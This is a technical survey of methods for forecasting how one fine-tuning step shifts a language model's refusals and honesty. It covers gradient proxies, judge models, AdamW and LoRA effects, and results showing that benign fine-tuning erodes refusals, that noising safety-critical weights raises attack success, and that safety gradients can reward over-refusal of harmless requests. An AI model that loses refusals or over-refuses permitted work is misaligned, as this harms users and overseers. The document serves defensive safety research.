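# Forecasting how a single fine-tuning step will shift a model's safety behavior

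## What a safety forecast has to predict

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually on a small set of examples from one field or in one style. Companies use it to turn a general chat model into a coding assistant or a medical helpdesk, for example. A well-documented side effect is that the model may comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. A safety forecast estimates this change before the training. Some forecasts cover a single update to the model's weights and others cover a run of several hundred, and a method that works for a single update may not work for the longer run.

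### Weights, gradients and steps

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers written as θ. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and a desired answer, and adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more probable. The loss for one pair is −log p(answer | prompt; θ), which is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability.

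The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Moving every weight a short way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. Training software averages the gradient over a small group of examples, the batch, and multiplies it by a small number, the learning rate η. In the simplest scheme, one optimizer step changes the weights from θ to θ + Δθ, where Δθ = −η∇L(θ). Most fine-tuning uses a more elaborate optimizer, AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the change to each weight accordingly. Its updates do not point exactly along the current gradient, so a forecast for a real step has to start from the update the optimizer will make.

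A fine-tuning run can take only 25 steps. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on 100 examples in batches of 20 and went through the data five times.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrices and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each matrix W that it adapts. The model then uses W + (α/r)BA in place of W, where α is a fixed scaling factor and r, the rank, is the narrow dimension of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 16.8 million to about 131,000. A forecast needs the effective change to W. For a small step, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) approximate this change in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* as BΔA + ΔBA, up to a constant. They drop the product ΔBΔA because it shrinks with the square of the learning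 rate.

### From an update to a judged answer

A safety forecast has to predict what the model will write after the update when someone asks it for help with a crime, and how a judge will rate the answer. The update Δθ is a list of numbers that anyone with access to the model can compute exactly before the step. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for fine-tuning without loss of safety, connects the update to the model's behavior through a safety measure S(θ). This is the average score s(y) of the model's responses y to a set of harmful prompts, with higher scores for safer responses. The forecast predicts the difference S(θ + Δθ) − S(θ).

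Researchers cannot estimate this difference directly with calculus, because a response consists of discrete tokens. If the model always picks its most probable token, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the response identical. A slightly larger change may switch an early token from "I" to "Sure", and everything after it then changes too. Researchers therefore use a differentiable proxy, a quantity that varies smoothly with the weights and stands in for the judged behavior. A simple proxy is the log-probability of a stock refusal. Qi, Wang and colleagues use a more elaborate one, the probability of "safe" that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, assigns to a continuous version of the response. They differentiate this probability with respect to the weights of the model being trained.

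With this arrangement, a forecast can go wrong in two ways. The calculation from update to proxy may be inaccurate, or either the proxy or the behavior may change without the other. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how weakly the proxy and the behavior can be linked. The researchers measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie in the model's internal state just before it begins to answer. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, this separation fell to half its original value within 25 of 200 steps, close to the final fraction of 0.45. By then, compliance with harmful requests had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points.

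### Scoring refusals and honesty

The usual measure of refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer. The judge is almost always another language model with a written rubric. Some rubrics use a yes or no, others a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, and the cut-off for an unsafe answer varies. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, had GPT-4 score answers to 330 harmful instructions and reported a harmfulness rate, the share of answers that received a 5. Qi, Wang and colleagues count a 4 or a 5 as a successful attack. The same answers can thus yield different rates, so comparing absolute figures across papers is unwise.

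Judges also have to classify answers that are neither refusals nor real help. Cao and colleagues had their judge label each answer as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text, and counted only compliance. A second judge from another model family agreed with the first on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after LoRA training and 93.3% after full fine-tuning.

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in safety as the attack success rate after fine-tuning minus the rate before it, so a positive number means the model became less safe. The sign is reversed for a change in S(θ), because a higher S is safer. A reader has to check which convention a paper uses before deciding whether a forecast had the right sign.

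Honesty needs a different test because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking about the same fact in two ways. Neutral questions establish the model's belief, meaning the answer it gives consistently when it has no incentive to say anything else. A pressure prompt then gives the model a task in which a falsehood would be useful. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the neutral answer, it counts as a lie, and the honesty score is 1 − P(Lie). A model with a wrong but consistent belief loses points for accuracy but not for honesty. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so fine-tuning that only made a model more evasive could raise its honesty score.

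Other tests measure whether a model admits ignorance. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes how supervised fine-tuning often leads models to fabricate plausible answers to questions outside their knowledge instead of expressing uncertainty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) uses MASK and a set of unanswerable questions. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had trouble following the benchmark's answer format after fine-tuning on Dolly, a common instruction dataset. Some of a measured change in honesty may come from such formatting failures.

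### Why anyone wants a forecast

In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on Alpaca, a widely used dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another instruction dataset, had a similar but somewhat smaller effect on both models. Explicitly harmful examples did far more damage, but a filter can look for those, whereas nothing in Alpaca looks suspicious.

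Later models have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on benign data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca with LoRA weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven models of the main experiment, by a median of 22 points. Training on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset) mostly left refusals unchanged, except in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. A rule of thumb such as "instructions are risky, mathematics is safe" would have been right for most of these runs but badly wrong for OLMo-2-13B.

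Companies that sell fine-tuning check for damage after training. Microsoft screens customers' training data for harmful content on its Azure platform, then tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* page describes checks on all fine-tuned models. The screening does little against data like Alpaca, and the later test can only reject a model after someone has paid to train it. A reliable forecast would let companies intervene earlier by dropping a batch, shrinking a step or changing its direction. It would also take less compute than generating and judging hundreds of answers after every step.

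### Ranking, sign and size

The least demanding forecast only ranks updates by risk. A ranking is enough to discard the worst fifth of a dataset. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), which filters training examples by their gradients, states explicitly that it needs no calibrated estimate of their effect.

Predicting the sign of the change is harder, because the forecaster must say whether an update will make the model less safe than it was before. The answer can depend on factors other than the data, such as the fine-tuning method. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. With full fine-tuning, its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, it fell to 2.4%. That fall is small and rests on two random seeds, so it may be partly noise, but the contrast with full fine-tuning is not noise. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA model's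 rate reached 44.8%, so a forecast of "slightly safer" would have been right only for the shorter run.

The size of the shift is the hardest target to predict, partly because it depends on the learning rate. In the *DataRx* experiments, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and saw substantially more damage in all three of their models and on most of seven tasks. Multiplying every update by the same factor need not change a ranking, but a forecast of size has to account for that factor and for whether damage grows in proportion to it.

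Chance also limits how accurate a forecast can be. Cao and colleagues repeated each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, and the resulting compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations, the seeds fell on both sides of the 10-point threshold that separated weakened refusals from intact ones. A forecast based only on the model and the dataset cannot account for this spread. A one-step forecast faces less randomness because the batch and the update are already fixed, but the safety measurement is still noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and examines, among other things, how repeatable a safety score is when the model samples its answers at random.

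Four scores recur in the literature as measures of how well predicted changes match realized ones:

- Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predicted and realized changes follow a straight line.
- Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only whether the order is right.
- Sign agreement is the share of updates for which prediction and outcome have the same sign.
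- AUC (area under the curve) applies when there are two groups, and it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

None of the four tests whether a forecast gets the size of the change right. If a method predicts safety changes of −3, −2 and −1 for three updates that actually raise safety by 1, 2 and 3, both correlations are a perfect 1, even though every sign is wrong. A forecast that is always ten times too large also has a Pearson correlation of 1. Judging size requires measuring the error in the units of the safety measure. Sign agreement also rewards predicting harm by default wherever damage is common. In the 21 Alpaca runs of Cao and colleagues, predicting harm every time without looking at the model would have scored 100%.

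### Prospective and retrospective results

A forecast is prospective if it uses only what exists before the update. For a single step, this includes the current weights, the batch and the optimizer's running averages, which together determine the weight change Δθ. Less is available for a whole run, because each later update depends on the weights that earlier updates produce. A retrospective analysis needs the changed model, so it can explain damage or trace it to particular examples, but it can't predict the damage before the update.

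A table of correlations can obscure whether a method predicts a safety change before fine-tuning or measures it afterward. Cao and colleagues find that the internal separation described above correlates strongly with lost refusals across fine-tuned versions of the same model (Spearman correlations between −0.69 and −0.93), but they measure it after training. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores each training example before fine-tuning by how strongly it pulls the model toward compliance. Wang and colleagues first train separate safe and harmful reference models, then compare each example's one-step update with the directions in which those models moved. Their method is still prospective because it evaluates the update before it happens.

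Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can cause broad misbehavior, known as emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues tested, before and after such fine-tuning, whether the gradients of insecure-code examples resemble the gradients of harmful answers more than the gradients of matched secure code do. In a Mistral model, the AUC was 0.431 before fine-tuning, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.865 after. In a Qwen model, it was 0.552 before and 0.604 after.

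## The first-order forecast: safety gradient times update

The simplest forecast treats the safety measure S as linear near the current weights θ. The predicted change in S is the sum of each entry of the safety gradient, ∇S(θ), multiplied by the planned change to the corresponding weight. The inputs are harder to get right than the arithmetic, because the safety gradient has to come from a differentiable proxy and the optimizer's change to the weights can differ greatly from the gradient of the training loss.

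### Deriving the formula

Suppose the weights move from θ to θ + Δθ in a straight line, and let t run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At each point, the safety measure changes at the rate ∇S(θ + tΔθ)·Δθ, where the dot stands for the inner product (multiply matching entries and add). Integrating this rate over the path gives the exact change:

S(θ + Δθ) − S(θ) = ∫₀¹ ∇S(θ + tΔθ)·Δθ dt

The exact formula requires the safety gradient at every point along the way. The first-order forecast uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole path:

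S(θ + Δθ) − S(θ) ≈ ∇S(θ)·Δθ

This is the first-order term of the Taylor expansion of S. ASCENT, by Qi, Wang and colleagues, is based on this term and applies it to each weight matrix separately. The results are summed to give the forecast for the model, and the separate values show which layers account for most of the predicted change.

In plain gradient descent, Δθ = −η∇L(θ), and the forecast becomes

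S(θ + Δθ) − S(θ) ≈ −η ∇S(θ)·∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the task gradient, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. If the inner product is positive, the weight changes that lower the task loss also lower safety on balance, and if it is negative, the step should make the model safer. Under plain gradient descent, the forecast splits into one contribution per example, because the gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients.

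The sign of the overlap matters as well as its size. Several defenses find directions in weight space that are important for safety and block all movement along them. Qi, Wang and colleagues object that movement along such a direction can raise safety as well as lower it. ASCENT therefore dampens only the components of an update that are predicted to lower safety.

### How large the error can be

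The forecast is wrong to the extent that the safety gradient changes along the path. Mathematicians call a function L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. (This constant L has nothing to do with the loss L(θ).) At point t the weights have moved a distance t‖Δθ‖, so the gradient differs from its starting value by at most Lt‖Δθ‖. The rate at which safety changes is then off by at most Lt‖Δθ‖². Integrating from 0 to 1 gives the bound

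|S(θ + Δθ) − S(θ) − ∇S(θ)·Δθ| ≤ (L/2)‖Δθ‖²

Forecasters also have only an estimate of the safety gradient. If the estimate is within ε of the true gradient, it can add up to ε‖Δθ‖ to the forecast's error. Qi, Wang and colleagues prove a combined bound for a weight matrix, showing that the error is at most ρε + (L/2)ρ² if the change has size at most ρ. They set ρ to 0.02 in their experiments, and the predicted and measured changes agreed well.

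Dividing the update by ten divides the curvature error by a hundred but the estimation error only by ten. The predicted change also shrinks by a factor of ten, so the estimation error stays the same size relative to it. A low learning rate can therefore make the curvature error small relative to the forecast, but it can't compensate for an inaccurate safety gradient.

The bound describes a worst case, and L is hard to determine for a model with billions of weights, so the bound is more useful for showing how the error grows than for estimating its size. A quadratic forecast tries to estimate the curvature term instead of just bounding it.

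### The log-probability of a written refusal

The easiest safety gradient to compute uses a refusal that the forecaster writes in advance, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." The proxy for safety is the average log-probability the model gives this sentence across a set of harmful prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning code can compute the proxy's gradient, because the log-probability is the fine-tuning loss with the sign reversed.

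The proxy measures relative changes, so a predicted fall of 0.1 means the probability of the refusal drops by about 10%, whatever it was before. That could matter for behavior if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.81, but not if it falls from 0.001 to 0.0009.

A more serious weakness is that the gradient may describe one particular sentence and not refusal in general. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tested this on Llama-3-8B with four harmful prompts. They paired the prompts with different target answers and computed the gradient for each, using only the output head, the model's last matrix. They compared the gradients' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The gradient of a stock refusal had a similarity of 0.30 with the gradient of an arbitrary fixed string, 0.23 with that of a fixed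 refusal that included an explanation, and −0.05 with that of safe answers written for each prompt. It was also about eight times as long as the gradient of the safe answers written for each prompt. A forecast based on the stock refusal's gradient could therefore show no change when an update makes the model refuse more thoughtfully.

That evidence is thin, covering only four prompts and one matrix, and other results are more encouraging. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took chat models corrupted by harmful fine-tuning and trained them for ten passes on a single request paired with the refusal "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." The attack success rate fell from 95.5% back to 0% in their Llama 3 8B model. In Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 98.8% to 10.0%, slightly below its level before the harmful training. If the gradient of a written refusal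 reflected only its exact wording, this training should not have restored refusals to hundreds of other requests. However, the researchers used a search algorithm to choose the example from 256 candidates, so an arbitrary refusal might work less well.

The models' prior training probably explains part of the contrast. A chat model already has stock refusals, and a sentence close to them may share their gradient. When Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". A forecaster would therefore do better to use a phrase the model often produces than to invent one.

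Another remedy is to count many phrasings of refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, adds up the probabilities of 22 refusal openings. Harmful fine-tuning reduced this sum from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. The sum is differentiable and clearly tracks large changes. But it covers only the opening words, so it misses refusals that start differently and counts an answer that apologizes and then helps as a refusal.

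### Refusing against complying

An update can make a refusal less likely without making compliance more likely, for example by changing the model's general style. A contrast between the two answers removes some of this ambiguity. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define a refusal margin for a prompt x:

m(θ) = log p(refusal | x; θ) − log p(helpful answer | x; θ)

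Let g_r be the gradient of the loss on the refusal and g_h the gradient of the loss on the helpful answer. Each loss is a negative log-probability, so the gradient of the margin is g_h − g_r. After a plain gradient step with learning rate η on a batch with gradient g, the margin changes by approximately η(g_r − g_h)·g. The margin rises if training on the batch resembles training on the refusal more than training on the helpful answer. An effect that raises both log-probabilities equally leaves the margin unchanged.

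For a safety forecast, x is a harmful request and the second answer complies with it. Someone has to write that answer or get it from an uncensored model, and the margin doesn't measure other ways of complying. The forecast can also count indiscriminate refusal as safety. Chen and colleagues studied harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients for refusing harmful requests aligned more closely with the gradients for refusing these harmless requests than with those for answering them. A forecast that uses a safety gradient calculated only from harmful prompts would therefore count a batch that trains the model to refuse these harmless requests as an improvement. Measuring the margin on harmless prompts as well would reveal the over-refusal.

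### Sampling answers and scoring them

Written answers are substitutes for what the model would say. A policy-gradient estimate, a technique from reinforcement learning, uses the model's own answers instead. If s(y) is the judge's score for answer y, the average score for a prompt is the sum of p(y | x; θ)s(y) over all possible answers. Differentiating this sum gives

∇S(θ) = E[s(y) ∇log p(y | x; θ)]

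The expectation E is an average over answers sampled from the model. The gradient passes only through the log-probability, so the judge can be any model or a person. Subtracting a constant from all the scores leaves the expected gradient unchanged but reduces the noise in its estimate.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study emergent misalignment. They sampled 10 answers to each of 44 questions, had Qwen 3 32B score each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9, and subtracted the average score for that question. Suppose nine answers score 9 and one scores 2. The average is 8.3, so each good answer receives a weight of 0.7 and the bad one a weight of −6.3. The bad answer then counts as much as the nine good ones together, so the estimate is sensitive to whether such an answer appears among the ten.

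If all ten answers receive the same score, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing. This is a serious problem for a forecast because a well-behaved model almost always gives safe answers. Paulo and colleagues avoided it by sampling from the model after it had become misaligned, noting that misaligned answers are very rare in the original model. A forecaster who has only the original model would need far more samples, or bad answers from another source.

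### Differentiating through a judge

The remaining option is to use a judge whose score is itself differentiable. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, introduced this estimator as part of a method called Expected Safety Impact (ESI). Qi, Wang and colleagues later refined it for ASCENT. The calculation runs as follows:

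1. The model answers harmful prompts. At each position, it produces one number per token in its vocabulary, the logits l.
2. A Gumbel-Softmax step replaces the chosen token with a list of token weights, softmax((l + n)/τ). The random noise n imitates sampling. A low temperature τ puts nearly all the weight on one token.
3. A matrix of zeros and ones matches each token to the identical token in the judge's vocabulary.
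4. The judge, Llama Guard 3, reads the weighted tokens and returns the probability that the answer is safe.
5. The chain rule carries the gradient of this probability back through the matching matrix and the token weights to the weights of the model.

This gradient is based on the model's own answers and the judge's assessment of their meaning, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a stock phrase. However, the judge receives blends of tokens that never occur in real text. Lowering the temperature makes the blends more realistic but tends to make the gradients erratic. The calculation also omits tokens that have no exact match in the judge's vocabulary. The method requires access to the judge's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4o, and the forecast will miss anything the judge fails to recognize.

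Qi, Wu and colleagues tested whether the gradient can be used to find the weights that matter for safety. They scored each weight by multiplying the absolute value of its gradient entry by an estimate of how much the weight varies, then added random noise to the 1% of weights with the highest scores. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the attack success rate on the HarmBench set of harmful requests from 15.3% to 59.1%. Adding noise to a random 1% of weights gave a rate of 15.6%, and the best competing selection method gave 37.6%. The gradient contains information about safety, but the test discards the signs of its entries, and a forecast depends on them.

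ASCENT refines how the derivative of the judge's score is computed. ESI passes the token weights through an auxiliary softmax before differentiating, whereas Qi, Wang and colleagues differentiate with respect to the token weights directly. A softmax has a derivative close to zero when one token holds nearly all the weight, so the extra step can distort the signal when the answer is most definite. When they put ESI's estimator back into ASCENT and changed nothing else, the attack success rate was 6 to 8 points higher in all 16 combinations of model and task.

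### What the optimizer does to the gradient

A good safety gradient still gives a poor forecast if the forecaster multiplies it by the wrong update. Many training scripts first clip the task gradient, which means shrinking the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit. Clipping changes the size of a plain gradient step but not its direction. AdamW then makes larger alterations. With g_t as the gradient at step t and all operations carried out separately for each weight, it computes

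m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

Δθ = −η m̂_t/(√v̂_t + δ) − ηλθ

The hats show that the two averages have been divided by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, respectively, to correct for starting at zero. The small constant δ prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of weight decay.

The running average m is the momentum. With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the current batch contributes only a tenth of the new m_t, and the rest comes from earlier batches. An update can therefore lower safety even when the current batch is harmless. Dividing by √v̂ rescales each weight's change by the typical size of its past gradients, so a weight with tiny but consistent gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. It also means the update no longer splits into a separate contribution from each example, because every example in the batch affects the scaling of the others.

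Weight decay shrinks every trainable weight slightly and adds −ηλ∇S(θ)·θ to the forecast, regardless of the training data. *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025), on choosing training data for vision-language models, includes this term when scoring examples. In LoRA training, the decay acts on the adapter, so it pulls the model back toward its original weights.

For a single known batch, the forecaster can find Δθ exactly by taking the step on a copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages. Approximations are useful when there are thousands of candidate batches or examples to compare. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) writes the update as −ηPg, where P is a fixed matrix that represents the optimizer. P leaves the gradient g unchanged for plain gradient descent and rescales the gradient for each weight for Adam. The formula has no term for momentum from earlier batches.

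*Filter-then-Weight* (2026) likewise freezes Adam's scaling at its value from the previous step, on the grounds that v changes slowly during fine-tuning. With the scaling factors D fixed, the forecaster can rescale the safety gradient once instead of rescaling every candidate's gradient, because (D⊙g)·∇S = g·(D⊙∇S), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The library *dattri-LLM* (2026) instead passes each example's gradient through the optimizer's actual update rule, which is more reliable at the start of a run, when there is no earlier scaling to reuse.

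### An example with two weights

On the first step, both of Adam's averages contain only the current gradient. After bias correction, m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so each weight changes by −η·g/(|g| + δ), ignoring weight decay. This is almost exactly −η times the sign of g, so every weight moves by about the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient.

Consider a model with two weights, a task gradient of (4, −0.1) and a safety gradient of (−1, −20). The task depends mostly on the first weight and safety mostly on the second.

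| Optimizer | Update | Effect through weight 1 | Effect through weight 2 | Predicted safety change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (−4η, 0.1η) | 4η | −2η | 2η |
| Adam, first step | (−η, η) | η | −20η | −19η |

Plain gradient descent barely moves the second weight, and the forecast is a safety gain of 2η. With the same batch and starting model, Adam moves that weight ten times as far, and the forecast is a drop of 19η. The harm can't be predicted from the task loss, since both updates are forecast to reduce it, by 16.01η for gradient descent and 4.1η for Adam.

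Later in a run, the outcome depends on the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. Suppose the first weight's gradient has stayed near 4 while the second weight's gradient has alternated between 0.1 and −0.1. The second weight's momentum is then close to zero, but √v̂ is still about 0.1, so the weight hardly moves. The forecast becomes a gain of about η.

### How much the wrong optimizer costs

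Many established methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data don't account for the optimizer. *OptiSelect* (2026) points out that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK implicitly assume plain gradient descent. Newer methods such as LESS and TrackStar correct for Adam's scaling.

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the error introduced by assuming plain gradient descent when a model is trained with Adam. The Shapley value credits each training example with its average contribution to a model's performance over all possible subsets of the other examples. Computing it exactly would take an enormous number of training runs, so In-Run Data Shapley instead adds up each example's first-order effect on a validation loss, ℓ_val, during a single run. The original version assumed plain gradient descent. The Adam version replaces the training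 gradient with Adam's update, so the effect at each step is −η∇ℓ_val·m_t/(√v_t + δ). Replacing the validation loss with a safety measure turns this into a first-order safety forecast.

The mismatch was largest when the researchers trained separate models with the two optimizers. They estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets, and the values under plain gradient descent and Adam had a Pearson correlation of 0.058. In-run scores from separate runs correlated at about 0.11. These figures overstate the problem for a one-step forecast because the two optimizers had produced models with different weights.

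For a fairer comparison that starts from the same weights, the researchers measured the actual effect of one-step Adam updates on the validation loss within a single Adam run. Scores that assumed plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.84 with these effects, while scores that assumed Adam had a correlation of 0.999. The Adam scores' correlation stayed above 0.96 for learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, while that of the gradient descent scores was lower and unstable. A correlation of 0.84 may be good enough for a rough ranking, but it still allows reversals like the one in the two-weight example.

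Ding and colleagues also developed a faster approximation that linearizes Adam's scaling. Training with it ran at 95% of normal speed, and its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the full calculation. The correlation was only 0.75 during the first ten steps, so the approximation could be less accurate for a large part of a 25-step run. The experiments measured ordinary validation loss in small models, such as the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2. The argument doesn't depend on that loss, but the size of the error could be different for a safety measure in a large chat model.

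### What LoRA does to the weight change

With LoRA, the forecast needs the effective change to W. Written out in full, with the scaling factor and the small product term included, this is

ΔW = (α/r)(BΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA)

A forecaster can multiply this effective change by the safety gradient for W, as Qi, Wang and colleagues do, or compute safety gradients for A and B and multiply them by ΔA and ΔB. By the chain rule, the two methods agree except for the small product ΔB·ΔA, which only the effective change includes. Multiplying the safety gradient for W by ΔA and ΔB would be a mistake, because the gradient and the changes use different coordinates.

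LoRA training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the adapter leaves the model unchanged at first. The term BΔA is then zero. The gradient for A is zero too, because changing A has no effect while B is zero. Without weight decay, A stays where it is on the first step and only the term ΔB·A remains. If G is the task gradient for the full matrix W, the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ, and a step of plain gradient descent produces

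ΔW = −η(α/r)² GAᵀA

In full fine-tuning, the weight change ΔW would be −ηG. LoRA multiplies this by the square of the scaling factor α/r. ASCENT uses α = 64 and r = 32, so the multiplier is 4. With Adam, the first step for B depends approximately on only the sign of the gradient, so ΔW is approximately −η(α/r)·sign(GAᵀ)A, and the scaling factor enters only once.

The factor AᵀA also restricts the direction of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, each row of ΔW has to be a linear combination of the 16 random rows of A, so the rows can vary in only 16 of 4,096 dimensions. Under plain gradient descent, the forecast averaged over many random choices of A is proportional to the forecast for full fine-tuning, but the forecast for a single A can differ from that average, even in sign. A forecast for a real LoRA step therefore has to use the A that the training run will start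 from.

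## How closely one-step forecasts match measured changes

ASCENT provides the most direct test of first-order forecasts against measured safety changes. Qi, Wang and colleagues changed the weights of two chat models by known amounts and had two judges rate the models' answers before and after. The forecasts agreed well with the changes in the ratings, but the researchers had built the weight changes from the safety gradient, which makes their effects easier to predict than those of an ordinary training step. Other studies cover ordinary steps but compare the forecast with changes in loss, a simpler quantity than judged safety.

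### A test on judged answers

The researchers fine-tuned each of the two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on four tasks: summarizing dialogues, classifying news, solving school mathematics problems and answering questions from OpenBookQA. ASCENT recomputes the safety gradient at regular checkpoints, using 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench. The tests took place at these checkpoints, so they always used a newly computed gradient.

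At each checkpoint, the researchers tried six changes to the weights. They split the safety gradient of each weight matrix into singular components, which are simple patterns that add up to the whole matrix, each with its own strength. ASCENT keeps the 32 strongest. Combining these in proportion to their strengths gives the change of rank 32 or less that should raise safety most for its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The six changes were this combination, two random combinations of the same 32 components, and the reverse of each. The researchers scaled every change to four lengths, from a quarter to twice ASCENT's working length of 0.02 for each matrix.

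The researchers computed the first-order forecast for each change. To measure the actual change, they had the model answer 100 HarmBench prompts not used for the gradient. Llama Guard 3 estimated the probability that each answer was safe. GPT-4o gave each answer a compliance score q from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a safety score of (5 − q)/4.

| Size relative to working size | Llama Guard: Pearson | Llama Guard: Spearman | Llama Guard: sign agreement | GPT-4o: Pearson | GPT-4o: Spearman | GPT-4o: sign agreement |
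|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 97.4% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 96.2% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 92.8% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 94.3% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 85.7% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 80.9% |

The GPT-4o columns are stronger evidence, because Llama Guard also supplied the gradient used in the forecast. A weight change could raise Llama Guard's rating by exploiting its errors, and that would still count as a successful forecast. GPT-4o had no part in the forecast, yet its Pearson correlations are only 0.06 to 0.09 lower, so most of the agreement holds with a second judge. It also holds on new prompts, although these came from the same benchmark as the prompts used to compute the gradient.

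The correlations also give a rough idea of how the error grows. If each measured change is a multiple of the forecast plus an error uncorrelated with it, then a correlation of r means that the standard deviation of the error is √(1/r² − 1) times that of the predictable part. For Llama Guard, this ratio is 0.29, 0.33, 0.43 and 0.83 from the smallest size to the largest. It almost doubles between the last two sizes, which is consistent with error caused by curvature.

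Between the two smallest sizes, however, the ratio barely changes, so part of the error must shrink along with the forecast. An error in the estimated safety gradient would do this. The table pools results from two models, so differences in how strongly they respond could have the same effect. Random noise in the ratings would affect small changes more than large ones, so it probably mattered little here. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ratio is 0.65 at the working size and 1.08 at twice that size, where the error is larger than the predictable part.

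### Why these changes were easy to predict

Qi, Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the forecast is reliable when ASCENT deliberately makes a model safer. The weight changes they chose suit that purpose because they are exactly the kind ASCENT applies. Forecasting the side effects of an ordinary training step is harder.

The forecast for a matrix equals the length of the safety gradient times the length of the weight change times the cosine of the angle between them. The bound on the curvature error, (L/2)‖ΔW‖², depends on the length of the weight change but not on the angle. A weight change almost perpendicular to the safety gradient therefore has a tiny forecast, but its error bound is as large as for a change of the same length along the gradient.

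ASCENT's combination aligns with the safety gradient as closely as its rank allows. A random mixture of the same 32 components that favors none of them typically has a forecast about 18% as large (1/√32). For a random change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the typical forecast is about 0.02% of the maximum (1/4,096). Real task updates are not random, and some may overlap heavily with the safety gradient. But nobody selected them for that overlap, so a typical one probably has a much smaller forecast, relative to its possible error, than any of the six tested changes.

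Testing each change in both directions makes sign agreement more meaningful, because a forecaster who always predicted harm would be right only about half the time. But it also makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For example, a forecast could always have the right sign but contain no information about size. If the predicted and realized sizes were each independently 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and there were equal numbers of positive and negative changes, the Pearson correlation would still be 0.86. The correlation of 0.84 that Qi, Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o could therefore come largely from predicting the direction correctly.

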